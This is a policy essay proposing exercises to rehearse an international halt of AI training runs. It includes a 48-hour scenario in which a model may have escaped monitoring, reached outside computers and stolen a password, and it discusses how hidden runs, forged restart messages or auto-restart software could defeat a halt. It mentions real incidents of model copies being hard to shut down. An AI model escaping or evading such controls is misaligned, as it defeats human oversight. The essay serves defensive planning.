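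None of these four proposals explains how to choose scenarios, but *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) offers a method. It describes each of four kinds of threat with three either-or features, such as intended or unintended, which gives eight combinations per threat, and then looks for a scenario to fit each combination. This guards against a narrow set of scenarios, such as an earlier American list of 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism.

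Mengesha and colleagues also rated which government capabilities each scenario would require. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, with no substitute for any of those 12. They treat this as an illustration because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. If the pattern holds, a country could pass most parts of a halt exercise and still be unable to carry out a halt.

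### A programme in five steps

The programme in the table combines these proposals with the record of oil, nuclear and health exercises. Nobody has adopted it. Its time limits are suggestions, and its costs are rough guesses that assume each idle chip costs $2.50 an hour.

| Step | Participants | Pass criteria | Likely cost | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unannounced contact test | Duty officers in governments, developers and data centres | Each sends an authenticated reply within 30 minutes and gets someone with authority on a call within two hours | Under $1 million a year for weekly tests | A dead number, or an official who answers but cannot reach a decision-maker |
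| 2. Tabletop on who may order a stop | Senior officials, company executives, lawyers and site operators | For every site, participants name who can order a stop, under which law, and that person's deputy | $100,000 to $500,000 | No legal power to stop a run, or two offices that both claim it |
| 3. Data exercise | Developers, cloud providers and a neutral data office | Within 24 hours the office has a full list of covered runs and has found every error the organisers planted | $1 million to $3 million the first time | Unlisted runs, or disagreement about which runs count |
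| 4. Technical drill at one site | One developer, its site operator and outside observers | A real run stops within an hour of the order, stays stopped for six hours and then resumes from its saved state | About $2 million for 100,000 chips idle for eight hours | Software that restarts the run, or a copy that staff forgot |
| 5. Simultaneous stop | At least two states, their developers and inspectors | Every covered run stops on time, inspectors find a run hidden for the exercise, and nobody restarts early | About $84 million for 200,000 chips idle for a week, plus staff | A run moved elsewhere, or inspections too slow for governments to tolerate |

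The contact test should include a question that only a decision-maker can answer, such as whether the government would accept an inspection that day. WHO's Crystal exercises show that an office can reply to an email and still be hard to reach by telephone. Organisers should run the tests at random times, including local nights and holidays.

The people who hold the relevant posts should attend the tabletop exercise and bring the laws and contracts they would rely on. By the end, they should have drafted a stop order for one real site and stated its legal authority in the order. If they cannot identify that authority, legislators will know what is missing. Participants should also settle who may order a restart, because OpenAI apparently had no clear answer to that before July.

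In the data exercise, each developer would report where its covered runs are, when they started, how many chips they use and how much computation they have performed. Cloud providers would report separately so that the data office could compare the reports. The office would also need records of which chips ran which job, because totals alone could hide a secret run. For example, a developer might declare that 20,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second, performed 5.2 × 10^24 operations in ten days. At full speed they could have performed about 1.7 × 10^25, so the declaration implies that they ran at 30% of their rating, which is believable. But 15,000 of the chips running at 40% would give the same total and leave 5,000 free for a secret run.

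The technical drill would disrupt training less than one might expect, because large runs often fail and resume. Engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of everything needed to continue. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model. Proving that a run has stopped and will stay stopped is harder. The operator would authenticate the order, save a checkpoint, end the job and disable any software that restarts jobs automatically. Observers would then compare the job records with the site's power use and search for other copies.

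Before the simultaneous stop, the organisers would secretly ask one developer to keep a small training run going, and the inspectors would have to find it. If inspectors only visited sites that had declared a stop, they would learn little about cheating. Developers could save money by using the idle chips to serve customers with existing models. The site would then still draw a lot of power, so inspectors would need something other than power use to tell this work from training. The first exercise should probably leave the chips idle, and later ones should allow this work, because a real halt would.

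Organisers could run the contact tests every week, the next three steps once a year and the simultaneous stop every two or three years. They should not attempt the simultaneous stop until participants have passed the data exercise, because inspectors need a reliable list of runs to confirm that every covered run has stopped.

### A 48-hour scenario

An organiser could test the decisions that lead from a warning to a halt in one weekend, without stopping any real training. In an invented scenario, states A, B and C have agreed to stop their covered training runs together if a model in training gains unauthorised access to outside computers. Participants work in shifts from their own offices.

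| Hour | Inject | Decision it forces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At 02:00 on a Saturday in state A, an employee of a developer reports that monitoring of a training run failed for 40 minutes. In that time the cluster sent encrypted data to an unknown server. | Whether A should warn the other states now or investigate first |
| 3 | An outside evaluator says the data could have come from an escaping model or from a misconfigured backup | Whether to stop that one run provisionally |
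| 6 | The developer disputes the report and produces a maintenance record that would explain the gap. Someone created the record after the gap. | Whose account to accept, and who checks it |
| 10 | Controllers tell A to warn the others if it has not done so. B acknowledges within minutes. C does not answer. | Which other channel to try, and how long to wait |
| 18 | Investigators find a password for the developer's monitoring system on the unknown server | Whether A and B should stop all their covered runs without C |
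| 26 | A site in B reports that it has stopped, but still draws 40% of its usual power | Whether to count it as stopped |
| 31 | A forged message says that C has complied and that all sites may restart | Whether operators obey it |
| 36 | C replies that it could not tell whether the first warning was genuine, and asks for proof that A and B have stopped | What evidence to show C |
| 44 | Investigators deliver their final finding | Whether to continue the halt or stand down |

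In the first six hours, participants have to act on evidence that may have an innocent explanation, so they need to weigh it against the cost of a stop. If the suspect run uses 100,000 chips, stopping it for a day costs about $6 million at the assumed rate. That may be a reasonable price for time to investigate, but a stop across three countries would cost far more. The late maintenance record should make participants suspicious, but it is not proof, because honest engineers also write up their work afterwards. Participants should ask for the original logs.

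The fictional agreement deliberately has no rule about silence, so that participants discover they need one. If silence counts as refusal, a state can block a halt by not answering, but if it counts as consent, the others may announce a halt that C has never heard of. The trigger in the IEA's old oil-sharing system came close to treating silence as consent. For an AI halt, A and B might do better to stop for 72 hours and resume unless C has joined by then. C would still gain up to three days of training time over A and B, which they might find hard to accept.

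The forged message should arrive at a shift change and look convincing. It could have the right format and reference number but carry a digital signature made with a key that the parties withdrew a month earlier. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Operators pass if they check the signature, call the supposed sender back on a registered number and stay stopped. If even one site restarts, the exercise has found a serious fault. The controllers should also send a genuine stand-down message at the end, to check that operators don't simply reject every message.

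The organisers should prepare two endings and draw one by lot on the day, so that participants cannot assume a halt is the right answer. In one ending, a misconfigured backup copied the password, and in the other, the model stole it.

Two days is long enough for fatigue and handovers to cause mistakes that would not show up in a two-hour tabletop. It is too short for full verification, so the exercise includes a check of only the one doubtful site in B.

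### Keeping the exercise from causing an emergency

On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The US Federal Communications Commission found that a supervisor at the state's emergency agency had started an unannounced drill at a shift change by playing staff a recorded warning. The recording began and ended with repetitions of the word "exercise", but it also contained the sentence "this is not a drill". One officer thought the attack was real and sent the public alert, which the software allowed a single person to do. The agency had no correction ready and took 38 minutes to send one to phones.

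A false order to stop AI training would frighten fewer people, but a rival government might take it for a trick or a sign of a real attack. Exercise messages should therefore never claim to be real, even within the scenario. They should also carry an electronic mark that makes the systems controlling real training runs reject them. Sending a live order should require two people, and organisers should prepare a cancellation before any exercise begins. They also need a reserved phrase that means "this part is real", in case a real emergency happens during the exercise.

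The exercise mark has to be separate from the sender's signature. The forged stand-down message, for example, would carry a valid exercise mark and an invalid signature, so operators could practise spotting a forgery with no risk to a real run. The last two steps of the programme do stop real training, so participants should agree beforehand on a list of runs that an exercise order may stop, and their systems should reject an order to stop any other run.

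### Trade secrets and competition law

A developer can prove that a run has stopped without revealing how the model works. Inspectors need the site, the chips assigned to the run, its start and stop times and its power use, but not the training data or the model's design. A rival could still use these facts to work out how large the next model will be. The data office could therefore keep the detailed records and give other participants only the number of covered runs and whether each has stopped. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest anonymised or aggregated reporting for the same reason. Anonymity would work less well here, because so few companies train frontier models that others could often guess which company a figure described.

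Competition law is harder to satisfy. Wilkinson and colleagues want companies to develop "competition-proof" protocols with non-binding rules for a crisis, but a voluntary protocol would probably not remove the antitrust risk. The US Congress addressed this risk for the oil regime in 1975 by giving American oil companies a limited antitrust defence for helping to carry out the IEA's oil-sharing plans, with conditions such as government monitoring of their meetings.

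Where no similar law exists, a government should convene any exercise that involves several developers. It should have its competition authority approve the agenda, and it should keep release dates and prices out of the discussion. Each developer should respond to a simulated government order and make no promises to the others. A drill inside one company avoids most of this difficulty because no rival takes part.

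### Grading, publication and repeat tests

The people who design an exercise should not grade it. The evaluators need access to the computer logs and to staff without a manager present. They also need funding that the company under test cannot withdraw after a bad result.

Within three months the organisers should publish what failed, who must fix it and by when. They can withhold details that would help an attacker, but should still list the fault and its deadline. A public list with names would make it easier to see when nobody is acting on a finding, as happened after Exercise Alice.

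A fault should stay on the list, even if the manual has been revised, until the responsible organisation passes an unannounced retest of the same element, held within six months. For example, if a data centre failed because its software restarted the run, the operator should have to stop a run again and show that it stays stopped. Retesting takes little extra work because organisers repeat only the failed part, and it removes some of the incentive to make the next exercise easier.

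### Exercising an agreement that does not exist

There is little to rehearse yet for the simultaneous stop, because governments would first need at least a temporary agreement on which runs to stop, who may inspect them and when everyone may restart. Without it, the organisers would have to invent the hardest terms, and a government might refuse to take part for fear that others would later treat those terms as its position. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could supply terms for a fictional exercise, but no government has accepted them.

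The other steps are useful without a treaty. Companies and governments need working contacts for any serious AI incident, as the twelve-week gap between the intrusion in Australia and OpenAI's warning shows. A tabletop exercise can show legislators which powers they lack, and a technical drill would help a company that wanted to stop a run for its own reasons. Mengesha argues that imperfect coordination now is better than a perfect arrangement later, because institutions need time to learn. Arrangements could start within one country or between two, then spread.

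False confidence is a more serious danger. The cheap steps are the most likely to happen, and a government could run only contact tests for years and then announce that it was ready for a halt. Mengesha worries that organisations may treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation, and a passed drill could have the same effect. Outside evaluators of AI models already face a similar problem. They told NPR that their tests often fail to predict how a system will behave in the real world (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

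It would help to word reports carefully, for example by saying that one operator stopped one declared run in 50 minutes and that nobody looked for undeclared ones. Governments should not claim that they can verify a halt until inspectors have repeatedly found hidden runs. Some people will still read more into a success than the report supports, which is a reason to start the data exercise and the technical drill early, since they are more likely than telephone tests to produce embarrassing results.

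### What could begin now

A developer could hold the technical drill within months, using its own staff and computers. The drill would measure the time from decision to stop, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published for its pauses. It would also give legislators evidence about shutdown switches. Requiring such switches has support in both American parties, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, though experts doubt that shutting down all AI systems would be practical. Stopping one training run on a company's own chips is much easier, and the company would learn something important if it failed.

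Regulators could begin by testing existing reporting deadlines, several of which Zhang and colleagues list. California requires large developers to report within 24 hours an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and the EU's voluntary code allows two to five days for some of the most serious incidents. A regulator could send a company a mock incident, clearly marked as an exercise, and see whether a usable report arrives in time. These deadlines would be far too long for the 48-hour scenario, in which A has to warn the other states within ten hours.

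A few allied states could start contact tests and a joint tabletop through their AI safety institutes, which already test models together. Wilkinson and colleagues propose basing rapid-response teams in this network, starting with countries that already share intelligence. The group could work out the message formats and marks that a wider exercise would need, but it could not show how a rival state would behave.

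### Whether outside evaluators could watch

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The published descriptions of these pledges do not mention halt drills, so outside evaluators could observe a drill only if the company agreed.

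Having outsiders observe a drill looks feasible at Anthropic. By mid-October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. METR cannot see customer data or model architecture, but observers of a drill could manage without these. It also cannot see legally privileged information, which could matter because Anthropic might treat a drill's records as privileged if its lawyers directed the drill.

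Anthropic's other evaluators would be less suitable. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, has narrow access and needs approval to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, has relevant skills. However, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and by that standard Accenture should not certify a halt drill.

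OpenAI was further behind in October, when it said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It had also just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, the case could discourage staff from speaking to observers. That would seriously weaken a drill, because an engineer may be the only person who knows about a copy of the model missing from the official list.

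Evaluators would also have to work faster than they usually do. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. That is a reasonable pace for a long document, but observers of a halt drill would have to confirm within hours that a run had stopped. They could confirm this only for the runs and computers they were allowed to see. If a developer also rented chips from a cloud provider, an evaluator in the developer's offices would need the provider's records to know whether training had continued on those chips.

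## Would rehearsing a halt reassure or alarm rival states?

A government that watched a rival stop its AI training for a drill might conclude that the rival was serious about being able to stop. It might also suspect that the rival was hiding other training or preparing to make everyone else stop. Nobody has held such a drill, so both readings are inferred from other kinds of exercise.

### How a drill could reassure

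A government's promise to halt means little if the government has no way to keep it. OpenAI needed ten days to shut down the last known copy of one model on its own computers, so a rival has good reason to doubt that a whole country could carry out a halt in a week. A successful drill would reduce that doubt. It would also introduce officials from each side to one another, which could make them less likely to misread a late reply or a strange power reading in a real emergency.

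The drill's cost might also show good faith. Economists call this a costly signal, an idea Michael Spence set out in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot directly see an applicant's ability, but they can infer something about it from a difficult degree if able people find it easier to earn. James Fearon applied similar reasoning to states in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government can signal its intentions by spending money it will not get back, or by putting itself in a position where breaking its word later would hurt it.

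A drill's total cost matters less than whether it would cost a dishonest state more than an honest one. The week-long stop of 200,000 chips proposed earlier would cost either kind of state about $84 million. Suppose that being believed is worth $1 billion to each, and that the dishonest state has a secret training programme worth $5 billion, which it would lose if inspectors found it. The honest state gains $916 million from the drill. The dishonest state gains the same amount minus its expected loss, so it will also take part unless the inspectors have at least an 18% chance of finding the programme. These values are invented, but they illustrate why a drill without a search for hidden runs proves little about a state's intentions.

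| Feature of a drill | Cost to a state that means to comply | Extra cost to a state that means to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing that it will take place | Almost none | Almost none |
| Idling declared chips for a week | About $84 million for 200,000 chips | None, if the secret run is elsewhere |
| Letting outsiders choose the hour | Some disruption | It must be ready to hide the secret run at any time |
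| Comparing chip purchases with declared sites | Some commercial secrecy | It must forge records that suppliers also hold |
| Inspecting undeclared buildings at short notice | Some commercial and military secrecy | It may lose the secret run, and its credibility |

### How a drill could alarm

The last two features in the table are the most convincing, but they also reveal the most. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre has stopped knows its location, its rough size and how long its staff take to respond. A hostile government could use this to plan sabotage, or to work out how much warning it would need to deny its rival. A state may therefore refuse to admit inspectors even if it has nothing to hide about its training.

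A drill could also hide continued AI work. If a government stops its declared training runs in front of observers but continues a secret one, its rival may be reassured when it should be alarmed. Even an honest drill could raise suspicion, because an outsider who sees a site fall idle cannot tell whether the work has stopped or moved elsewhere.

The third source of alarm is coercion. Suppose the United States and its allies practised halting AI development together and inspecting one another's data centres, without China. Chinese officials might think the allies were rehearsing a demand that China stop too, backed by chip restrictions or harsher measures. They could fear this even if they believed the allies were sincere, since a coalition that was serious about a halt would have more reason to impose it on others.

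### Able Archer 83

The most famous exercise said to have alarmed a rival is Able Archer 83, which NATO held in November 1983. In this command-post exercise, headquarters staff exchanged messages to practise moving from conventional war to the release of nuclear weapons, while most troops stayed where they were. NATO held the exercise regularly, but that year it used some new procedures and message formats. Relations between NATO and the Soviet Union were already very bad, since the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner in September and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe.

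Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland raised their readiness during the exercise. An American intelligence estimate of 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. In *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990, declassified in 2015), the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called that estimate too confident and thought the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger".

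Simon Miles disputes this in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He uses material from the former Soviet bloc to argue that the bloc's intelligence services recognised Able Archer as an exercise and that the leadership did not expect an attack. He also found that the Soviet programme for detecting preparations for a nuclear strike, which features in most accounts of the scare, was still at an early stage in 1983. Other historians still think the danger was real, partly because of the air units' alert.

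Miles's account of the leadership seems more likely, because it relies on Soviet-bloc material that the American reviewers of 1990 did not have. But a unit can prepare for war while its leaders think war unlikely, and a local mistake could still have been serious. NATO did not know at the time how its exercise looked from Moscow, and experts with far better access still disagree. The organisers of a halt drill would probably not know how it looked to rival states unless they asked, but they could at least tell those states in advance about anything new in the format.

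### Whether exercises provoke adversaries

North Korea regularly denounces joint exercises by the United States and South Korea as preparation for invasion. In *War Games* (2012), Vito D'Orazio used event data to check whether North Korea's behaviour became more hostile during these exercises, and found no systematic increase. Its denunciations were therefore a poor guide to its actions.

In *Deterrence and Restraint* (2022), a study of joint exercises around the world, Raymond Kuo and Brian Blankenship found that exercises made conflict more likely to escalate when the partners had no alliance, but not when they were allies. They argue that an alliance treaty limits what each partner can expect from the other, while an exercise alone may embolden a partner to take risks. For a halt, the equivalent of the treaty would be a published agreement on what participants may do with their ability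 to stop training, especially whether they may use it to pressure outsiders.

Neither study can fully separate the effect of an exercise from the reasons for holding it. Governments sometimes postpone exercises when tension would make them dangerous or inconvenient, as the United States and South Korea did around the 2018 Winter Olympics. The exercises that go ahead may therefore be the less provocative ones, which would make exercises in general look safer than they are.

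The military comparison is also limited because a halt drill should be less provocative. Soldiers on exercise practise what the rival fears, and may already be close to its border, whereas an AI developer that stops a run is practising restraint, and its chips pose no threat while idle. Deception is a bigger problem with a halt drill, though, because satellite images can show how many tanks are in a field but not what a data centre is computing.

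### The Vienna Document

European states have agreed on rules meant to make military exercises less alarming. The Vienna Document, which covers the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), requires a state to announce a large exercise at least 42 days beforehand and to invite observers if the exercise is larger still. The thresholds below are from the 2011 version.

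| | Advance notice | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces | 250 | 250 |
| Troops in an amphibious, helicopter or parachute landing | 3,000 | 3,500 |

Reaching any one of these figures is enough. If an exercise comes as a surprise to the troops themselves, the state doesn't have to announce it until it begins, and has to admit observers only if it lasts more than 72 hours.

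Thresholds like these leave gaps. A command-post exercise such as Able Archer moves too few troops to reach them, even if its content is alarming. States can also stay just below a limit. For the Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, 300 below the number that requires observers, and Western governments believed the true figure was much higher. A rule that required notice when a drill idled more than a certain number of AI chips would have similar gaps, because it would miss a tabletop exercise about forcing another country to stop, and a state could split one large drill into several small ones.

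The rules also depend on states wanting to follow them. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain its troop build-up near the border, and Russia did not give an adequate answer. Russian forces were then in Belarus for a joint exercise due to end on 20 February, and many of them invaded Ukraine on 24 February. This is the clearest recent example of an exercise serving as cover, and foreign governments recognised it through other intelligence rather than the notification rules.

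The document is still in force but much weaker. Russia stopped supplying its annual military data in 2023, but the practice of observing exercises has partly survived. In September 2025, Belarus invited foreign officers, including Americans, to watch part of that year's Zapad exercise.

Advance notice would be a much bigger problem for a halt drill than for a military exercise. Forty-two days' notice would reassure a rival that an idle data centre was not a sign of war, but it would also give a cheating developer six weeks to finish a secret training run or move it. A reasonable compromise might be to announce a period of several weeks and let the evaluators choose the hour when the drill starts.

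### An oil exercise in China

In January 2015 the IEA held its first Emergency Response Exercise in China, in the port of Ningbo. China was the world's largest oil importer but not a member of the agency. More than 70 people from 13 countries took part over two days, including officials and industry staff from China, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *IEA holds first Emergency Response Exercise in China* (2015). They began with a briefing on the IEA's emergency procedures, then worked together on responses to two imaginary supply disruptions. The British government and BP China supported the event.

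In the Ningbo exercise, nobody had to release any oil and, as far as the published account shows, China didn't have to reveal where it kept its stocks. China became an associate of the IEA later in 2015 and took part in its email exercise of February 2018. The Ningbo exercise may have helped, but China presumably agreed to host it because relations were already improving, so this sequence is only weak evidence that it did.

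China and the IEA's members also shared an interest in avoiding oil shortages, which hurt all of them. In AI, a country may see a rival's pause as a chance to catch up. Ningbo is therefore better evidence about how to run an exercise than about rivals' motives for joining one. It suggests that discussing fictional events on the more suspicious side's territory, with its own experts in the room, need not look like a threat.

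### The US-China channel on AI incidents

The United States and China have now agreed to set up something they could rehearse. At talks between their officials on AI in New York on 20 September 2026, the US proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC the two sides wanted to discuss protocols for dangers such as runaway AI agents.

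Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. The White House announced that the countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's foreign ministry announced the same two measures in very similar terms, but the two accounts differ in several ways.

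The two governments differ most visibly over what to call the technology. The White House says the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* points out that the Chinese statement refers to AI throughout. The Chinese foreign ministry has said only that it respects the American term. Because of this difference, an automated system or a tired duty officer could fail to match an "SI incident" in one language with an "AI incident" in another.

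China's commerce ministry also said that the AI dialogue falls under the two countries' trade negotiations, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, and that the first session had already taken place, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. But Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, citing the US administration, called the November talks "inaugural". If the trade negotiators do run the channel, a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it.

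The two governments also disagree about the larger purpose. Two days before the summit, Trump told the United Nations that the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI" (The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026)). Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* reported that when a journalist asked whether the narrow incident channel reflected American thinking, the Chinese spokesman replied that the UN should remain the main forum but that China was willing to talk to Washington too.

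Neither announcement defined an incident or named the people who would answer a message. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. He added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. A possible starting point is China's 2025 guidelines for generative AI services, which Zhang and colleagues describe as sorting security incidents into ten categories and four severity levels.

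### What has happened since September

Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover methods of testing advanced models before release, and that the channel would let the US and China alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel, but did not say it was already working.

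Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would check this. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The two governments had again described the same meeting differently, which is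 a reason to put the channel's rules in a single text in both languages.

United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported on 21 November that the next session of the dialogue would be held on 27 November. There appears to be no public confirmation that the session happened, or that anyone has sent a message over the channel.

### A contact test as the first exercise

A test message on this channel would not reveal any data centres or stop any training. It would not exclude China, and it would practise something both governments have already said they want. It is therefore probably the least alarming exercise with any practical value, though this is a judgement.

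The hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union, who were worse enemies than today's rivals, is a good precedent for rehearsing a halt. The two countries set it up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, and operators tested it every hour by sending each other harmless texts, including passages from literature. It was working when the leaders needed it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The hourly tests probably also made messages less alarming, because operators who received one every hour would not assume that a new message meant a crisis.

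The AI channel could start with a test at an agreed time, marked as an exercise in both languages. After several successful tests, the two sides could agree on a two-week period in which each would send one message at an hour of its choice. Given the time difference, both would soon learn whether the other had anyone on duty at night. Fully unannounced tests, the first step of the programme proposed earlier, could follow. Each government should tell the other about changes to the message format before using them.

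If the United States and its allies start contact tests among themselves first, they should describe the tests to Beijing and offer it the same test. Otherwise Beijing could see a harmless telephone exercise as the start of a coalition.

A line that passes every technical test can still go unanswered for political reasons. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and the two countries used it little after agreeing to restore it in November 2023, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. It might help to staff the AI line with duty officers who have standing permission to acknowledge any message, so that answering is not a political choice each time.

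Passing a contact test is also almost no evidence that a government intends to honor a halt, because one that planned to cheat would answer just as promptly. Repeated failure is more informative, because a state that will not acknowledge a harmless message is unlikely to cooperate on anything harder.

After the test, the two sides could learn more about each other without revealing much by holding a desk exercise on OpenAI's July break-in. Each government would separately write down the hour when it would have notified the other and what it would have said, then the two would compare answers. If one would have sent a warning on the first day and the other only after Hugging Face went public about the break-in, they would discover that they disagree about when to notify each other before it mattered.
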